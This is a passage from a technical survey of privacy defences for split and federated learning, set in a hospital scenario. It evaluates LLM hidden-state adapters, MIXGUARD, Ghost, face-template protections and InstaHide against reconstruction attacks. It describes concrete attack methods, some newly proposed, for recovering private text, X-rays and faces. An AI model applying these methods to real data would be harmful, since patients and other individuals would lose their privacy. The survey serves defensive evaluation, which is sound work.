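where W_down reduces the 4,096 numbers to r numbers (256, 512 or 1,024), W_up expands them to 4,096 again, LN rescales a vector to a standard size, and GELU is a smooth nonlinear function. The adapters have fewer than 0.3% as many weights as the model and add 5.6% to 8.4% to the response time.

Training is another minimax game, this time against a simulated attacker that names each token from its hidden state. The adapters follow

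min over G of [(1 − λ) · L_next − λ · L_attack]

where L_next is the model's loss at predicting the next token and a higher λ favours privacy. The attacker gets three updates for each update of the adapters.

Such adapters usually add a correction δ(h) to the hidden state h, giving h + δ(h). Noorbakhsh and colleagues prove that this removes no information if δ always changes by less than h does. For example, if δ(h) = 0.5h, an attacker can divide by 1.5 to recover h. In their experiments, these adapters reduced the simulated attacker's accuracy to about 50%, but a new attacker recovered over 85% of tokens from the same hidden states. Their own adapters therefore replace the hidden state instead of adding to it.

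The paper uses perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, to measure how the protection affects the model's predictions. Lower perplexity is better. A model that gives every correct next token a probability of one in ten has a loss of ln 10, about 2.3, and a perplexity of 10, which is equivalent to choosing among ten equally likely tokens. The table gives the attacker's token accuracy and then the perplexity for Llama-2-7B with r = 256 and λ = 0.5.

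| Defence | Airline reviews | Medical text | Legal cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.4%, 32.9 | 85.1%, 17.3 | 94.7%, 10.0 |
| Adapters, headline result | 50.8%, 90.1 | 51.0%, 60.1 | 51.2%, 11.9 |
| Adapters, separately trained attacker | 63.4%, 90.1 | 53.7%, 60.1 | 53.8%, 11.9 |
| Laplace noise, scale 0.1 | 64.9%, 75.2 | 61.1%, 31.5 | 85.8%, 17.4 |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.5 | 17.2%, 2,537 | 26.7%, 4,222 | 56.2%, 903 |
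| NoPeek's penalty | 81.7%, 258.6 | 75.5%, 35.5 | 92.5%, 67.4 |

The attacker's headline accuracy of about 51% is probably too low. Noorbakhsh and colleagues attribute it to an attacker trained from scratch on the protected hidden states, but in their fuller results, the same three numbers appear for the simulated attacker used during training. The separately trained attacker was more accurate in those results, especially on airline reviews.

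With the corrected numbers, the adapters are clearly better than noise only on legal text, where they cut the attacker's accuracy by about 40 points while the typical probability of the correct next token fell from 10% to 8.4%. On airline reviews, simple Laplace noise gave almost the same protection at a lower perplexity. On medical text, the adapters more than tripled the perplexity, and the typical probability of the correct token fell from 5.8% to 1.7%, a drop that a hospital would notice in its summaries. The exact increase in perplexity is uncertain because the fuller results give an undefended perplexity of 25.9 for medical text instead of 17.3.

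A stronger privacy weight may be better for some text. Raising λ to 0.9 cut the separate attacker's accuracy on airline reviews from 63.4% to 38.9%, while perplexity rose only from 90.1 to 95.9. On legal text it cut accuracy to 34.5%, but perplexity rose to 30.9.

The adapters tend to hide rare words more than common ones. With r = 512 and λ = 0.9, the attacker recovered 54% to 58% of "sensitive" tokens, about 30 to 35 percentage points less than for common ones. But Noorbakhsh and colleagues count every token outside a list of 118 frequent words and punctuation marks as sensitive. In one review, the adapters hid the route code but not the airline's name, and the change from "Good" to "nice" counted as protection. All their attackers guess each token separately. A real attacker could use a language model to fill the gaps from context, which might work well on medical notes full of stock phrases.

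### Does the bottleneck remove information?

Reducing 4,096 numbers to 256 could still leave enough information to identify each token, because the client only sends vectors that come from text. Identifying one of 32,000 tokens takes 15 bits, and 256 numbers of 16 bits each can hold 4,096 bits. Noorbakhsh and colleagues argue that the reduction must lose information, which is true for arbitrary vectors but not necessarily for these. Their bound on the attacker's success grows with the amount of information the adapter can carry, so at this width it is far above 100% and doesn't limit the attacker.

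In the paper's own comparison, keeping only the 256 directions in which the hidden states vary most, without adversarial training, left the attacker's accuracy on airline reviews at 87.2%. So the protection seems to come from the adversarial training, which makes tokens hard for a classifier to read, rather than from the narrow layer.

The adapters add no noise, and their components are analytic like those of the original model, so the reasoning of Nikolaou and colleagues probably applies to them too. If it does, different prompts still produce different protected states. Noorbakhsh and colleagues assume that the server knows the adapters' weights. Such a server could run SIPIT through the adapters, trying candidates until one matches exactly. None of their three attacks does this, and this attack would be the first to test before trusting the method with patients' notes.

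### Mixing a note with other texts

MIXGUARD, which Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) introduce in *The Art of Mixology*, protects notes during fine-tuning. It uses the U-shaped arrangement and assumes an honest-but-curious server that sees both the hidden states and the gradients. For each private text, the client does the following:

1. It inserts secret random tokens into the text.
2. It runs the private text and some unrelated support texts through its first layers.
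3. It sends the server several weighted sums of their hidden states, using secret weights that it draws anew for every batch.
4. The server runs its layers on each sum and returns the results.
5. The client combines the results so that the support texts cancel out, and a small calibration network corrects the remaining error.

Suppose h is the hidden state of the private text and u is the hidden state of one support text. The client sends 5h + 4u and 7h + 6u. Three times the first minus twice the second is h, and only the client knows to use 3 and −2. If h is 4 and u is 10, the client sends 60 and 88. A server that doubles its inputs returns 120 and 176, and the client computes 3 × 120 − 2 × 176 = 8, which is twice h.

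This is exact only if the server's computation is linear. If the server squared its inputs, the client would get −4,688 instead of 16. Transformer layers are also nonlinear, so the client first trains the calibration network on public text, for which it can safely send the true hidden states as well. The client also adds noise to the gradients it returns, adding more where the calibration network makes a larger correction.

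MIXGUARD reduced accuracy slightly. Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba, scored 45.5% on school mathematics problems with MIXGUARD and 46.9% with ordinary training. MIXGUARD lowered the ROUGE-L of an attack on the hidden states from 0.76 to 0.04. It protected gradients less well, lowering the score of an attack on them from 0.74 to 0.30. On a grammar task, it increased the time per example from 0.037 to 0.113 seconds and the traffic from 8 to 40 megabytes. Homomorphic encryption would take an estimated 4,455 seconds.

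Chen, Gao and colleagues also tested attackers who know the method and train a network to undo the mixing. One attacker learned from the public text in the calibration stage, where the server receives mixed and true hidden states side by side, and scored at most 0.15. Another simulated the mixing on its own text for twice as long. It scored below 0.05 when it inserted its own random tokens, but up to 0.29 when it left them out. Since an attacker can leave them out, 0.29 is the fairer estimate.

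A more direct attack seems possible, although these tests did not include it. The private hidden state is always an exact combination of the messages, and most of the experiments used only three messages. The server would then need to find only three numbers, which are the same for every position in the text. If it knows the client's first layers, it can compute the hidden state of each possible first token and check whether some combination of the three messages produces it. A wrong token would almost never fit, because three numbers would have to match all 2,048 coordinates of a Qwen3-1.7B hidden state. Once the server has the three numbers, it can recover the hidden states for the whole text and run SIPIT on them. The secret tokens would appear as odd words in the recovered note.

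The client's first layers start as a copy of a public model, so the attack should be easiest at the first training step. Fine-tuning usually changes these layers only a little. MIXGUARD may therefore depend on keeping both these layers and the mixture weights secret.

### Replacing the words

Hospitals that fine-tune a language model by federated learning share gradients instead of hidden states, and gradient inversion can be even more accurate on text than on images. DAGER, a 2024 attack, recovers a single sentence almost perfectly from its gradients. In *Mitigating Gradient Inversion Risks in Language Models via Token Obfuscation*, Feng, Ma and colleagues (2026) respond by changing the text before training. Their method, Ghost, relies on tokens that have similar embeddings but different meanings.

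For each token in the vocabulary, Ghost takes the 70 tokens with the closest embeddings. It removes those likely to mean the same thing as the original token, such as other forms of the same word, tokens that have the original among their own closest 70, and tokens that share too many neighbours with it. The rest are possible substitutes. The client then tries the substitutes at each position in a sentence and keeps the one whose hidden states are closest to the original's across all layers. It repeats this until the sentence stops improving.

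In one sentence in the paper, about a compromise, Ghost turned the phrase "apparently ends six months of stalled negotiations" into "bizarre concluded THREE kilometers had discouraged tensions". The two phrases share no words, so the ROUGE score is zero, but "concluded" and "discouraged" still hint at the original. Feng and colleagues also asked people to compare the meanings of such pairs, because automatic scores based on embeddings would favour the similarity that Ghost preserves.

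Ghost lowered DAGER's ROUGE-1 against four generative models from between 0.87 and 1.00 to between 0.02 and 0.08, while deleting 99% of the gradient had almost no effect on the score. DAGER can still recover the text that the client trained on, but that text contains substitutes for the original words. So Ghost's protection depends entirely on the attacker being unable to work back from the substitutes to the originals.

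Feng and colleagues therefore gave the attacker the complete altered text and all of Ghost's settings. Four strategies used embedding similarity to guess the original of each substitute, and a fifth used Llama-3.2-3B, trained to translate altered text back. The best ROUGE-1 was 0.29. An attacker could probably do better by combining the two approaches, using a language model to find the most plausible sentence among the possible originals.

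The loss in performance varies widely. The accuracy of BERT-base, an older and smaller language model, fell from 92% to 82% on film reviews and from 76% to 63% on tweets, although the largest DeBERTa model lost only two points on the reviews. Llama-2-7B's perplexity on emails rose from 3.4 to 5.6, while Llama-2-13B's perplexity on news rose from 3.3 to 58.7. Ghost also seems unsuitable for training a model to learn facts. A classifier that sorts notes by urgency might work despite wrong words, but a model that writes summaries could learn the wrong drugs and doses.

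### Which one fits

| Defence | Protects | Against someone who sees | What the attacker must lack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy adapters | Prompts, when the model is in use | Hidden states | Officially nothing, but probably a search over candidate tokens |
| MIXGUARD | Text and labels, during fine-tuning | Hidden states and gradients | The mixing weights, and probably the client's first layers |
| Ghost | Text, during federated fine-tuning | Gradients | A way to tell which original each substitute replaced |

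A hospital that only wants summaries from a finished model could use the adapters, but on medical text they leave over half of the tokens readable and make the model much worse. For fine-tuning, MIXGUARD loses less accuracy than Ghost and also protects the labels, while Ghost needs no change to the training procedure. If the hospital can run a smaller model entirely on its own machines, that would be safer than any of the three for notes that identify patients.

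## Testing a defence against an attacker who knows it

Some of the defences described so far failed when the attack changed. AdvFace's noise ruined the output of decoders trained on clean features but not that of a decoder retrained on noisy features, and de-censoring recovered attributes that a simulated attacker had missed. *Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models* (2020) recommends testing a defence against an adaptive attacker, who designs the attack after the defence is final and with full knowledge of it.

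Before the hospitals publish any features, they could run this test:

1. Give the attacker the defence's code, settings and trained weights, and hold back only the secret keys. Otherwise the defence may look strong just because the attacker doesn't know what it does.
2. Retrain the attack on protected features. A decoder trained on clean features may fail because protected ones look unfamiliar, even if the information is still there.
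3. Average over the defence's randomness. Noise that hides a patient in one copy of a vector may not do so in a hundred copies.
4. Give the attacker a strong prior, meaning a good model of what real inputs look like. A blurry reconstruction may only show that the attacker knew little about X-rays.
5. Try attacks with a different goal, such as identifying the patient without rebuilding the image. Features that give a poor picture can still give a name.
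6. Report the worst-protected patients as well as the average, which can look good even if the defence fails some patients completely.

Published tests often omit the later steps. *DiffusedSplitFed* trains separate attackers on its protected features, which covers the second step. But those attackers minimise pixel error, and the paper reports only image-similarity scores. The test also leaves out adaptive attacks that combine several training rounds.

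### Stripping out the randomness

Suppose a hospital adds fresh noise with standard deviation σ every time it sends a patient's vector. An attacker who averages n copies reduces the noise to σ/√n, so 100 copies leave a tenth of it. *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2023) tests this kind of averaging on classifiers that add random noise to their features. Averaging ten answers at each step left the attacker a tenth as many steps for the same number of queries, but it still weakened the defences.

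Some noise is even easier to remove. *PRIVEE* (2025) perturbs the confidence scores that a jointly trained model returns. A larger random draw always gives a larger score, so an attacker can repeat a query and keep the smallest score. The attacker's error approached zero with more repeats at every noise setting, so the paper recommends detecting repeated inputs and limiting queries.

Sometimes a single copy is enough. *Model Inversion meets Cryptographic Fuzzy Extractors* (Prabhakar, Xu and Saxena, 2025) studied ways to check a face without storing its embedding, the vector that a recognition network computes from a photograph. One scheme, Facial-FE, rounds the embedding to the nearest point of a regular grid. It stores a hash (a scrambled value that is hard to reverse) and the offset from the embedding to the grid point. The offset reveals a lot about the face, so the researchers also tried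 a version that measures the offset from a random grid point.

Picking the grid point at random barely helps. Suppose the grid points are the multiples of 10 and one coordinate of the embedding is 23. The original scheme stores 20 − 23 = −3. If the random version picks 70, it stores 70 − 23 = 47. The attacker rounds 47 to 50, subtracts 50 from 47, and gets −3 again. Any other grid point would give the same answer.

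An older attack that took no account of the defence succeeded against the random version only 0.8% of the time, so testing with that attack alone would have made the defence look almost perfect. Prabhakar and colleagues removed the random part first, then trained a diffusion model to draw faces from what was left. Their attack produced a matching face for 66.5% of 1,000 people.

They also broke a scheme that hides the embedding by adding a random combination of known vectors. Each enrolment gives the attacker 120 equations for 180 unknown numbers, so the attack needs two enrolments. With two enrolments of the same image, they recovered the embedding exactly for all 1,000 images tested. The attack would not work as well on two different photographs of a person, because their embeddings differ slightly.

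### Searching with a diffusion model

He and colleagues used smoothness as the prior for their white-box search, and GLASS used an image generator. *DRAG* (Lei, Chen and Chen, 2025) uses Stable Diffusion, a public diffusion model trained on a huge range of pictures.

Their main target is CLIP, a widely used image encoder. The version they attack cuts a picture into 196 patches, turns each into a vector called a token, and passes the tokens through 12 layers. The client sends the tokens to the server, which knows the client's layers. The attack works like this:

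1. It starts from random noise and uses the diffusion model to estimate what clean picture the noise might contain.
2. It runs this estimate through the client's layers and measures how far the result is from the stolen features. The distance is 1 − (1/N) Σ cos(hᵢ, hᵢ*), where hᵢ and hᵢ* are the estimate's and the victim's vectors for token i, and N is the number of tokens.
3. It computes the gradient of this distance and uses it to steer the next denoising step.
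4. It adds a little noise back and repeats the steps, 16 times at each of 250 noise levels.

The diffusion model keeps the picture realistic while the gradient pulls it towards the victim's features. One picture takes about 33 minutes on a single graphics processor.

Lei and colleagues measured success partly with DINO, a separate vision network that compares what two pictures contain and gives identical pictures a score of 1. The table gives the scores for features from CLIP's twelfth and last layer, with each defence at its strongest setting.

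| Defence | Classifier's accuracy | Smoothness search | GLASS | DRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.9% | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.93 |
| DISCO | 78.0% | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| DISCO, attacker ignores weak channels | 78.0% | 0.21 | 0.49 | 0.76 |
| NoPeek | 77.9% | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.81 |

DISCO appears very effective against an attacker who doesn't adapt to it, and far less so against one who does. It removes half the channels, and the search fails because it still tries to match them. But the removed channels have unusually small values, so the attacker can spot them and leave them out of the distance. This change raises DRAG's score from 0.32 to 0.76. Even the higher score may understate the leak, because Lei and colleagues assume that the attacker doesn't have DISCO's filter network. An attacker who copied the client's software would have it and could run it inside the search.

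The NoPeek results show why the prior matters. NoPeek lowered the smoothness search's score from 0.65 to 0.37, but lowered DRAG's only from 0.93 to 0.81. A tester who used only the smoothness search would have overestimated how much of the picture NoPeek removed. The defences protected DINOv2, another popular encoder, even less. DRAG scored 0.95 on it without a defence, 0.94 against DISCO after adapting, and 0.91 against NoPeek.

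The sample has only ten images from each of three datasets, so differences of a few hundredths mean little. The DINOv2 results for DISCO's two weaker settings are also identical to four decimal places for all four attacks, which suggests a copying error. Still, the jump from 0.32 to 0.76 is probably too large to be due to chance.

DRAG's performance on chest X-rays is harder to predict. All three datasets contain ordinary photographs, the kind of image Stable Diffusion handles best. When Lei and colleagues replaced it with a diffusion model trained only on bedroom images, the undefended score at layer 12 fell from 0.93 to 0.72. An attacker who wanted to reconstruct X-rays would presumably train a diffusion model on a public X-ray collection first.

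Lei and colleagues also tested a defence in which the client shuffles the tokens before sending them. This takes almost no computation and doesn't affect a classifier that ignores token order. However, each token still contains some information about its original position. They trained a small network to guess the position, and it was exactly right 21.4% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random guessing. They then chose the arrangement that best fitted all the guesses together. The smoothness search failed on the shuffled tokens, but some of DRAG's pictures kept the main features of the original, in some cases even after the client had dropped half the tokens. The paper gives examples for this test but no scores.

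### Same person, different pixels

DRAG tries to recover the original picture. An attacker who wants to know who is in it can settle for less. Guo and Du (2026), in *FaceLinkGen*, compare two pairs of face images, using a face-recognition network to measure how similar the identities are:

| Pair | SSIM | PSNR | Identity similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two photographs of the same person | 0.24 | 10.4 dB | 0.586 |
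| A photograph and a version altered to change the identity | 0.84 | 26.8 dB | 0.008 |

If the second image in each pair were an attacker's reconstruction, PSNR and SSIM would rate the first attack a failure and the second a serious breach, when the reverse is true. Most of what these measures compare depends on lighting, pose, hair and background, whereas a person's identity depends on fairly subtle relationships that stay the same when the pose changes.

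This also explains why many reconstructions are blurry. If the features keep the identity but lose the pose, a decoder that minimises pixel error does best by averaging over the poses the person might have had. The result has a low PSNR and doesn't resemble any particular person, although the features may still identify the person.

People's judgements differ from these measures too. In *Privacy Assessment on Reconstructed Images*, Sun, Gazagnadou and colleagues (2023) rebuilt images from the gradients of 14 image classifiers, asked five people per image whether they could recognise it, and ranked the classifiers by how much each leaked. SSIM ordered pairs of classifiers as people did only about 65% of the time, and LPIPS about 70%, where chance would be 50%. Counting how often an ordinary image classifier named the right object in the reconstructions worked better. With a good classifier,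 this method agreed with people on about 85% of pairs.

FaceLinkGen attacks systems that convert a face on the user's phone into a protected template. The template looks like meaningless texture to a person, but a server can still recognise the face from it. The attack has three steps:

1. The attacker runs about 90,000 public photographs through the converter, which is on every user's phone.
2. An ordinary face-recognition network, the teacher, computes an identity vector from each original photograph. A second network, the student, learns to produce the same vector from the template. Training a student to copy a teacher in this way is called distillation.
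3. The attacker runs a stolen template through the student. The resulting vector can be matched against photographs of known people, or given to a diffusion model that draws new pictures of the same person.

Guo and Du tested PartialFace, FracFace and MinusFace, the feature-subtraction method of Mi and colleagues. Training the attack took less than two hours and cost at most $1.60 per system. Given a photograph of someone, the attack picked out a template made from another photograph of the same person 82% to 86% of the time. Matching two unprotected photographs worked 88% of the time, so the protection made little difference. Face++, a commercial face-verification service, accepted 90% to 99% of the newly generated faces at its strictest setting.

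They then removed the converter. This attacker had only 30 known pairs of photographs and templates, used to check the results, but could see that all three systems keep fine detail and discard broad shading. The attacker therefore trained the student on photographs put through a simple filter that does the same. One student worked on all three systems and was 92% to 96% accurate at determining whether a template and a photograph showed the same person. Face++ accepted at least one of five drawn faces in about 95% of cases. Amazon's service accepted only 45% to 57%, so the Face++ figures may overstate the attack's success.

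A later version of the paper adds decoders that try to rebuild the original pixels. It also adds DecoyFace, the defence that swaps in parts of another person's features. The table shows how often Amazon's service matched the attacker's picture to a different photograph of the same person.

| Attack | MinusFace | PartialFace | DecoyFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel decoder, simple training method | 0% | 3% | – |
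| Pixel decoder, better training method | 96% | 99% | 0% |
| Distillation | 78% | 89% | 42% |

The first version of the paper argued that recovering the original pixels is often impossible because the conversion destroys them. This was wrong for MinusFace and PartialFace. A decoder trained with the simple method had made them look safer than they were. DecoyFace better shows why the goal matters, since the good decoder never produced a match but distillation did in 42% of cases. This is far above the 2.9% exposure Ren and colleagues reported for one of their decoder attacks, although the test faces and matching method were different.

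Templates can also reveal attributes that recognition doesn't require. A network identified sex from DecoyFace's templates with 89% accuracy and race, out of seven groups, with 62%. It scored 94% and 71% on unprotected photographs.

Han, Li and Denzler (2026), in *Realistic Face Reconstruction from Facial Embeddings via Diffusion Models*, attack a later stage, the embeddings that a recognition system stores. They train a three-layer network to convert one system's embeddings into ones that a public face-generating diffusion model can use. Other recognition systems accepted 84% of the faces generated from PartialFace's embeddings, the same as for an unprotected recogniser. For MinusFace the figure was 68%, compared with 20% for an earlier attack. The acceptance thresholds were fairly lenient, since each system would also accept one stranger in 100. The test is also a bit unfair to the defences,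 which were designed to hide the input image, not to protect the embedding.

In face recognition, some leakage of identity is unavoidable because the server has to recognise people. A pneumonia classifier doesn't need to identify patients, so the hospitals can reasonably demand stronger protection of identity. They could adapt FaceLinkGen by training a student network to predict, from the shared features, the output of a teacher network that re-identifies patients from X-rays. If the student can match patients across scans, the features reveal identity, regardless of the PSNR of a reconstruction.

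### Looking for the worst case

Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, show that an average can be badly misleading. Their example is a "defence" that reveals whether one particular person was in the training set and nothing about anybody else. That person has no privacy, yet the defence scores better as the dataset grows, because the usual measure is the share of all records that an attacker can identify.

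Real models have a milder form of the same problem. Aerni and colleagues ran a membership inference attack on 20,000 models trained on random halves of CIFAR-10, with a false positive rate of 0.1%. Overall, the attack identified 4% of the training set. For the most exposed image, it detected membership in 99.9% of the models trained on that image. The exposed images tended to be mislabelled or unusual, such as a boat on land.

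Training thousands of models is too expensive for most testers. Aerni and colleagues suggest planting 500 deliberately vulnerable records, called canaries, and measuring the attack's success on those alone, which takes only 64 models. Mislabelled images make good canaries for ordinary training but don't work for a defence that ignores labels, so testers have to choose canaries to suit the defence. With suitable canaries and adapted attacks, the leakage from five published or well-known defences was about ten times what the usual tests had found.

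No one seems to have run an equivalent test on the reconstruction defences in the earlier sections, whose evaluations mostly report average scores. The hospitals could start with scans that are likely to stand out, such as those showing a pacemaker or an unusual spine, and report how many of these patients a re-identification network can match.

### When defenders can object

Defenders sometimes reply that an adaptive test gives the attacker too much. Whether this is fair depends on what the attacker is given.

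The most common objection is that a real system would have a secret key. Guo and Du recommend keys because they would prevent their attack from converting new faces. Han and colleagues' results suggest that it matters whether each user has a separate key. MLP-Hash scrambles embeddings with a random network that should differ for every user. Han and colleagues tested it with one network for everybody, and recognition systems accepted 66% of the rebuilt faces on average. With PolyProtect, which they tested with separate secret settings for each user, the average was 20%. The two methods differ in other ways, so the keys may not explain the whole gap.

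The objection is fair if each user or record has its own key, the key is stored somewhere the attacker can't reach, and nobody can work it out from the protected data. ARS probably fails the last condition because each hospital uses one mask for thousands of records. Prabhakar and colleagues point out that encrypting the vectors fails the second if the key is stored in the same database. Their scheme, Snapper-FE, avoids keeping a secret. It rounds the embedding and stores only hashes of the result, and their attack then did no better than guessing. However, the hashes can only be used to check for a match, so the hospitals couldn't train a pneumonia classifier on them.

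Another objection is that fresh noise makes every release different. *Practical Defences Against Model Inversion Attacks for Split Neural Networks* (2021) recommends such noise partly because a data owner can add it without the server's cooperation. But Lei and colleagues list this defence among those that GLASS got past, so a little fresh noise is not enough. With enough noise, knowing the method may hardly help an attacker. *SpliTEE* (2026) protects prompts to a language model with differential-privacy noise, and an attacker who knew how the noise was made did only slightly better than one who didn't. Using a second language model to tidy up the recovered text did not meaningfully improve the results.

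This holds only if the attacker can't collect many noisy copies of the same record. Where repeats are possible, the defender can limit them or reuse noise for the same input, as *ADS-C* (2026) does to stop people copying a classifier. Reused noise must depend on something secret, or the attacker could compute and subtract it.

Defenders also argue that real attackers have less data, time or access than the test allows, which is reasonable if the system enforces the limit. A server that never releases its encoder can cap the number of queries. A cap of a few hundred would have hindered the attack on MinusFace, which needed about 2,000 people with two images each to reach its full strength. But MinusFace's converter runs on the user's phone, where nobody can count the queries.

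The cost of an attack is rarely a good reason to consider a defence safe. Running DRAG on all 10,000 of a hospital's X-rays would take about 5,500 hours on one graphics processor. At the prices Guo and Du paid for the same type of processor, that is roughly $2,200 to $4,400, or less than 50 cents per patient.

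## What can be proved about reconstruction

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Data Reconstruction Attacks and Defenses* that even an attack designed for a particular defence may fail only because it was weak, and that experiments alone cannot rule this out. To rule it out, the hospitals would need a proof that no attacker can get the reconstruction error below a certain level.

They would also need a definition of success, which is harder to write than it looks. An attacker who publishes an average chest X-ray has produced something close to many patients' scans without learning anything about them. *Data Reconstruction* (Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) uses the Mona Lisa as an example. If every large image collection contains it, recovering it doesn't show that an attack worked. Comparing attacks with the best blind guess doesn't work either, because guessing the Mona Lisa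 would always succeed and no attack could do better, even one that recovered a private person's photograph.

One proposed test has the attacker produce pictures from the protected data, then measures how much more often they match the real dataset than a fresh dataset from the same source. The hospitals could run this test by comparing each rebuilt X-ray with both the scans in the dataset and scans of patients who were never in it.

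### What an encoder cannot hide

Encryption makes the protected versions of any two messages practically indistinguishable. Carlini, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *Is Private Learning Possible with Instance Encoding?*, ask whether protected training data can offer something similar. Instance encoding is their name for altering the data before an ordinary learning algorithm trains on it, which includes publishing features. They define privacy through a game:

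1. The attacker chooses two X-rays with the same diagnosis.
2. The hospital picks one at random, adds it to a dataset, encodes the dataset and publishes the result.
3. The attacker guesses which X-ray the hospital picked.

An encoding provides indistinguishability if no attacker can do noticeably better than a coin toss at telling which of two datasets was encoded. Carlini and colleagues prove that a useful encoding can't achieve this. Suppose a model trained on the encoded data learns to predict pneumonia, and would learn the opposite if every label were swapped. An attacker can then tell whether the labels were swapped by training a model on the published data and checking which way it predicts.

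These two datasets differ in every label, whereas the game allows only one record to change and its label must stay the same. The proof connects them through a second labelling rule, such as whether a portable machine took the scan. It uses four datasets:

- records labelled by pneumonia
- records where the pneumonia and machine labels agree
- records labelled by machine, where the two labels disagree
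- records labelled by the opposite of pneumonia

Each neighbouring pair shares a labelling rule. The attacker can almost always tell the two ends apart, so at least one of the three steps must account for a third of the difference. The proof then splits that step into single-record replacements. With n records, at least one replacement must change the attacker's answer with probability about 1/(3n).

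For 10,000 X-rays that is one in 30,000, which poses little threat to any single patient. But encodings that handle instances separately from their labels, such as shared features, can leak far more. Suppose an attacker uses encodings of other patients to train classifiers for 20 unrelated yes-or-no questions, each true of half the patients, and the features let the classifiers answer with 90% accuracy. When the attacker applies them to the published vector, about 18 answers should match the right patient, while a random patient would match at least 18 only about once in 5,000. This is a problem for ARS and TIPRDC because they aim to keep features useful for many tasks.

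An encoder built only for pneumonia has the same problem. If it adds fresh randomness each time, someone can encode an X-ray repeatedly and take a majority vote of the classifier's answers. Either this vote is almost perfect, or the classifier is reliable on some X-rays and little better than chance on others. If it is reliable only on some, the attacker can choose one X-ray of each kind and use the classifier's answer to guess which one the hospital encoded. Privacy is possible if a nearly perfect classifier already exists, because the hospital could publish that classifier's answers instead of features, but then nobody needs the training data.

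### How InstaHide failed

None of this proves that an attacker can rebuild an unknown X-ray. But Carlini and colleagues did rebuild images protected by InstaHide, an encoding that won a Bell Labs Prize in 2020. Its strongest version mixes two private pictures with four public ones, using random weights that add up to 1, and then flips the sign of each pixel at random. The designers published a challenge with 5,000 encodings of 100 private images, so each image appeared in about 100 encodings. The attack worked like this:

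1. It took the absolute value of every pixel. A pixel of 0.3 might have become −0.3, but its absolute value is 0.3 either way.
2. A neural network judged whether two encodings shared a private image. It was right 91% of the time, and a second network that compared an encoding with four others from the same group was right 96% of the time.
3. An algorithm used these judgements to group the encodings by private image.
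4. The attackers read the mixing weights from the published labels, which InstaHide mixes in the same proportions.
5. They searched for the 100 images that best explained all the encodings, treating the public pictures as noise.

The attack took under an hour and recovered nearly identical copies of the private images. It relied on being able to tell encodings apart, which is the weakness the theory predicts.

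Mixing in more public pictures made the attack work better, because their sum behaves more like random noise and averages out. Publishing only one encoding per image was also unsafe if the attacker had the public pictures. In a test with three public pictures per encoding, one network restored most of the missing signs, and a search found all three public pictures in 69% of cases, so subtracting them left the private image.

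### A weaker goal, and the cost of the stronger one

Features that fail the distinguishing game may still be hard to invert. Suppose a server receives only the sum of two patients' ages, 90. It can tell that the patients were not 20 and 30, but without other information it cannot tell whether they were 40 and 50 or 30 and 60. Liu and colleagues give a similar example in which a gradient reveals only the sum of the inputs. This gradient provides no differential privacy, but nobody can recover an individual input from it without prior knowledge. Non-invertibility is therefore a weaker goal that the impossibility results do not rule out.

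The stronger goal is expensive. When a hospital applies differential privacy to a single patient's features, the protected output M must satisfy

Pr[M(x) ∈ A] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ A]

for any two X-rays x and x′ and any set A of possible outputs. Here ε is the privacy budget, and smaller values give more privacy. At ε = 1, no output can be more than 2.7 times as likely for one patient as for another. If half the patients have pneumonia, even a perfect server could then diagnose at most 73% of them correctly. Differential privacy can work much better for a whole dataset, because the guarantee only has to hide one record among thousands. Here it must hide the only record there is.

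Ryu and colleagues measured how noise affects the accuracy of image classifiers split between a device and a server. The device limits each feature to the range −B to B and adds Laplace noise with scale 2B/ε. The server trains its own layers on clean and noisy features so that they tolerate the noise. With three convolutional layers on the device and ε = 10, accuracy on photographs of house numbers fell only from 93.0% to 90.4%. On CIFAR-10, the classifier was almost useless for any ε below 50. Even at ε = 200, its accuracy was 69.8%, compared with 84.5% without noise.

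At ε = 200, the white-box search recovered nothing meaningful from any of the four datasets, and Ryu and colleagues conclude that differential privacy is usable here. But e²⁰⁰ is about 7 × 10⁸⁶, so the formal guarantee is too weak to be useful, and any protection comes from the noise itself. The formula also covers each feature separately, so the true ε is larger and could reach 153,600 for a vector of 768 features. The search used smoothness as its prior, and attacks with diffusion models have since recovered much more from protected features.

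Ryu and colleagues suggest that noise does less harm when the images in each class look alike, as house numbers do. Chest X-rays also look alike, but those with pneumonia resemble those without it, so it is hard to predict how well adding noise would work for the hospitals.

### A limit on any attacker's error

In *Bounding the Invertibility of Privacy-preserving Instance Encoding using Fisher Information*, Maeng, Guo and colleagues (2023) prove a lower limit on the average reconstruction error of every attacker, including one who knows the encoder's weights and what typical images look like. The proof requires the encoder f to be smooth and to add Gaussian noise with variance σ² to its output. They make f smooth by replacing operations that have sharp corners.

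Suppose one pixel x produces one feature, f(x) = 3x, which is shared with added noise of standard deviation σ = 0.6. An attacker who divides the shared feature by 3 gets the pixel plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.2, for an MSE of 0.04. Fisher information measures how strongly the feature responds to the pixel compared with the noise. Here it is the squared slope divided by the noise variance, 9/0.36 = 25, and its reciprocal is the attacker's MSE, 0.04.

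This attacker is unbiased, meaning its guesses are right on average over the noise. The Cramér–Rao bound proves that no unbiased attacker can do better. However, real attackers use what they know about images. If pixels follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.25, always guessing the average gives an MSE of 0.0625, however much noise the hospital adds. The bound must therefore include the attacker's prior knowledge, which for this bell curve amounts to 1/0.25² = 16.

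The proof uses the van Trees inequality. For one pixel, it goes like this:

1. Let e be the attacker's error, x̂ − x. Let s be the slope, with respect to x, of the log-probability of the pixel and the feature together.
2. The attacker computes x̂ from the feature alone, so if the pixel changes while the feature stays fixed, the error changes at a rate of −1. Integration by parts then shows that the average of e · s is exactly 1 for every attacker.
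3. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of e² times the average of s² is at least the square of that number, which is also 1.
4. The average of s² is the Fisher information plus the prior information, because the cross term averages to zero.

In the example, the average squared error is at least 1/(25 + 16), or 0.024. For an image with d pixel values, the slopes form a table J with a row for each feature and a column for each pixel. The Fisher information becomes the matrix I(x) = JᵀJ/σ², and the bound is

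average MSE ≥ d / (Tr(E[I(x)]) + Tr(S))

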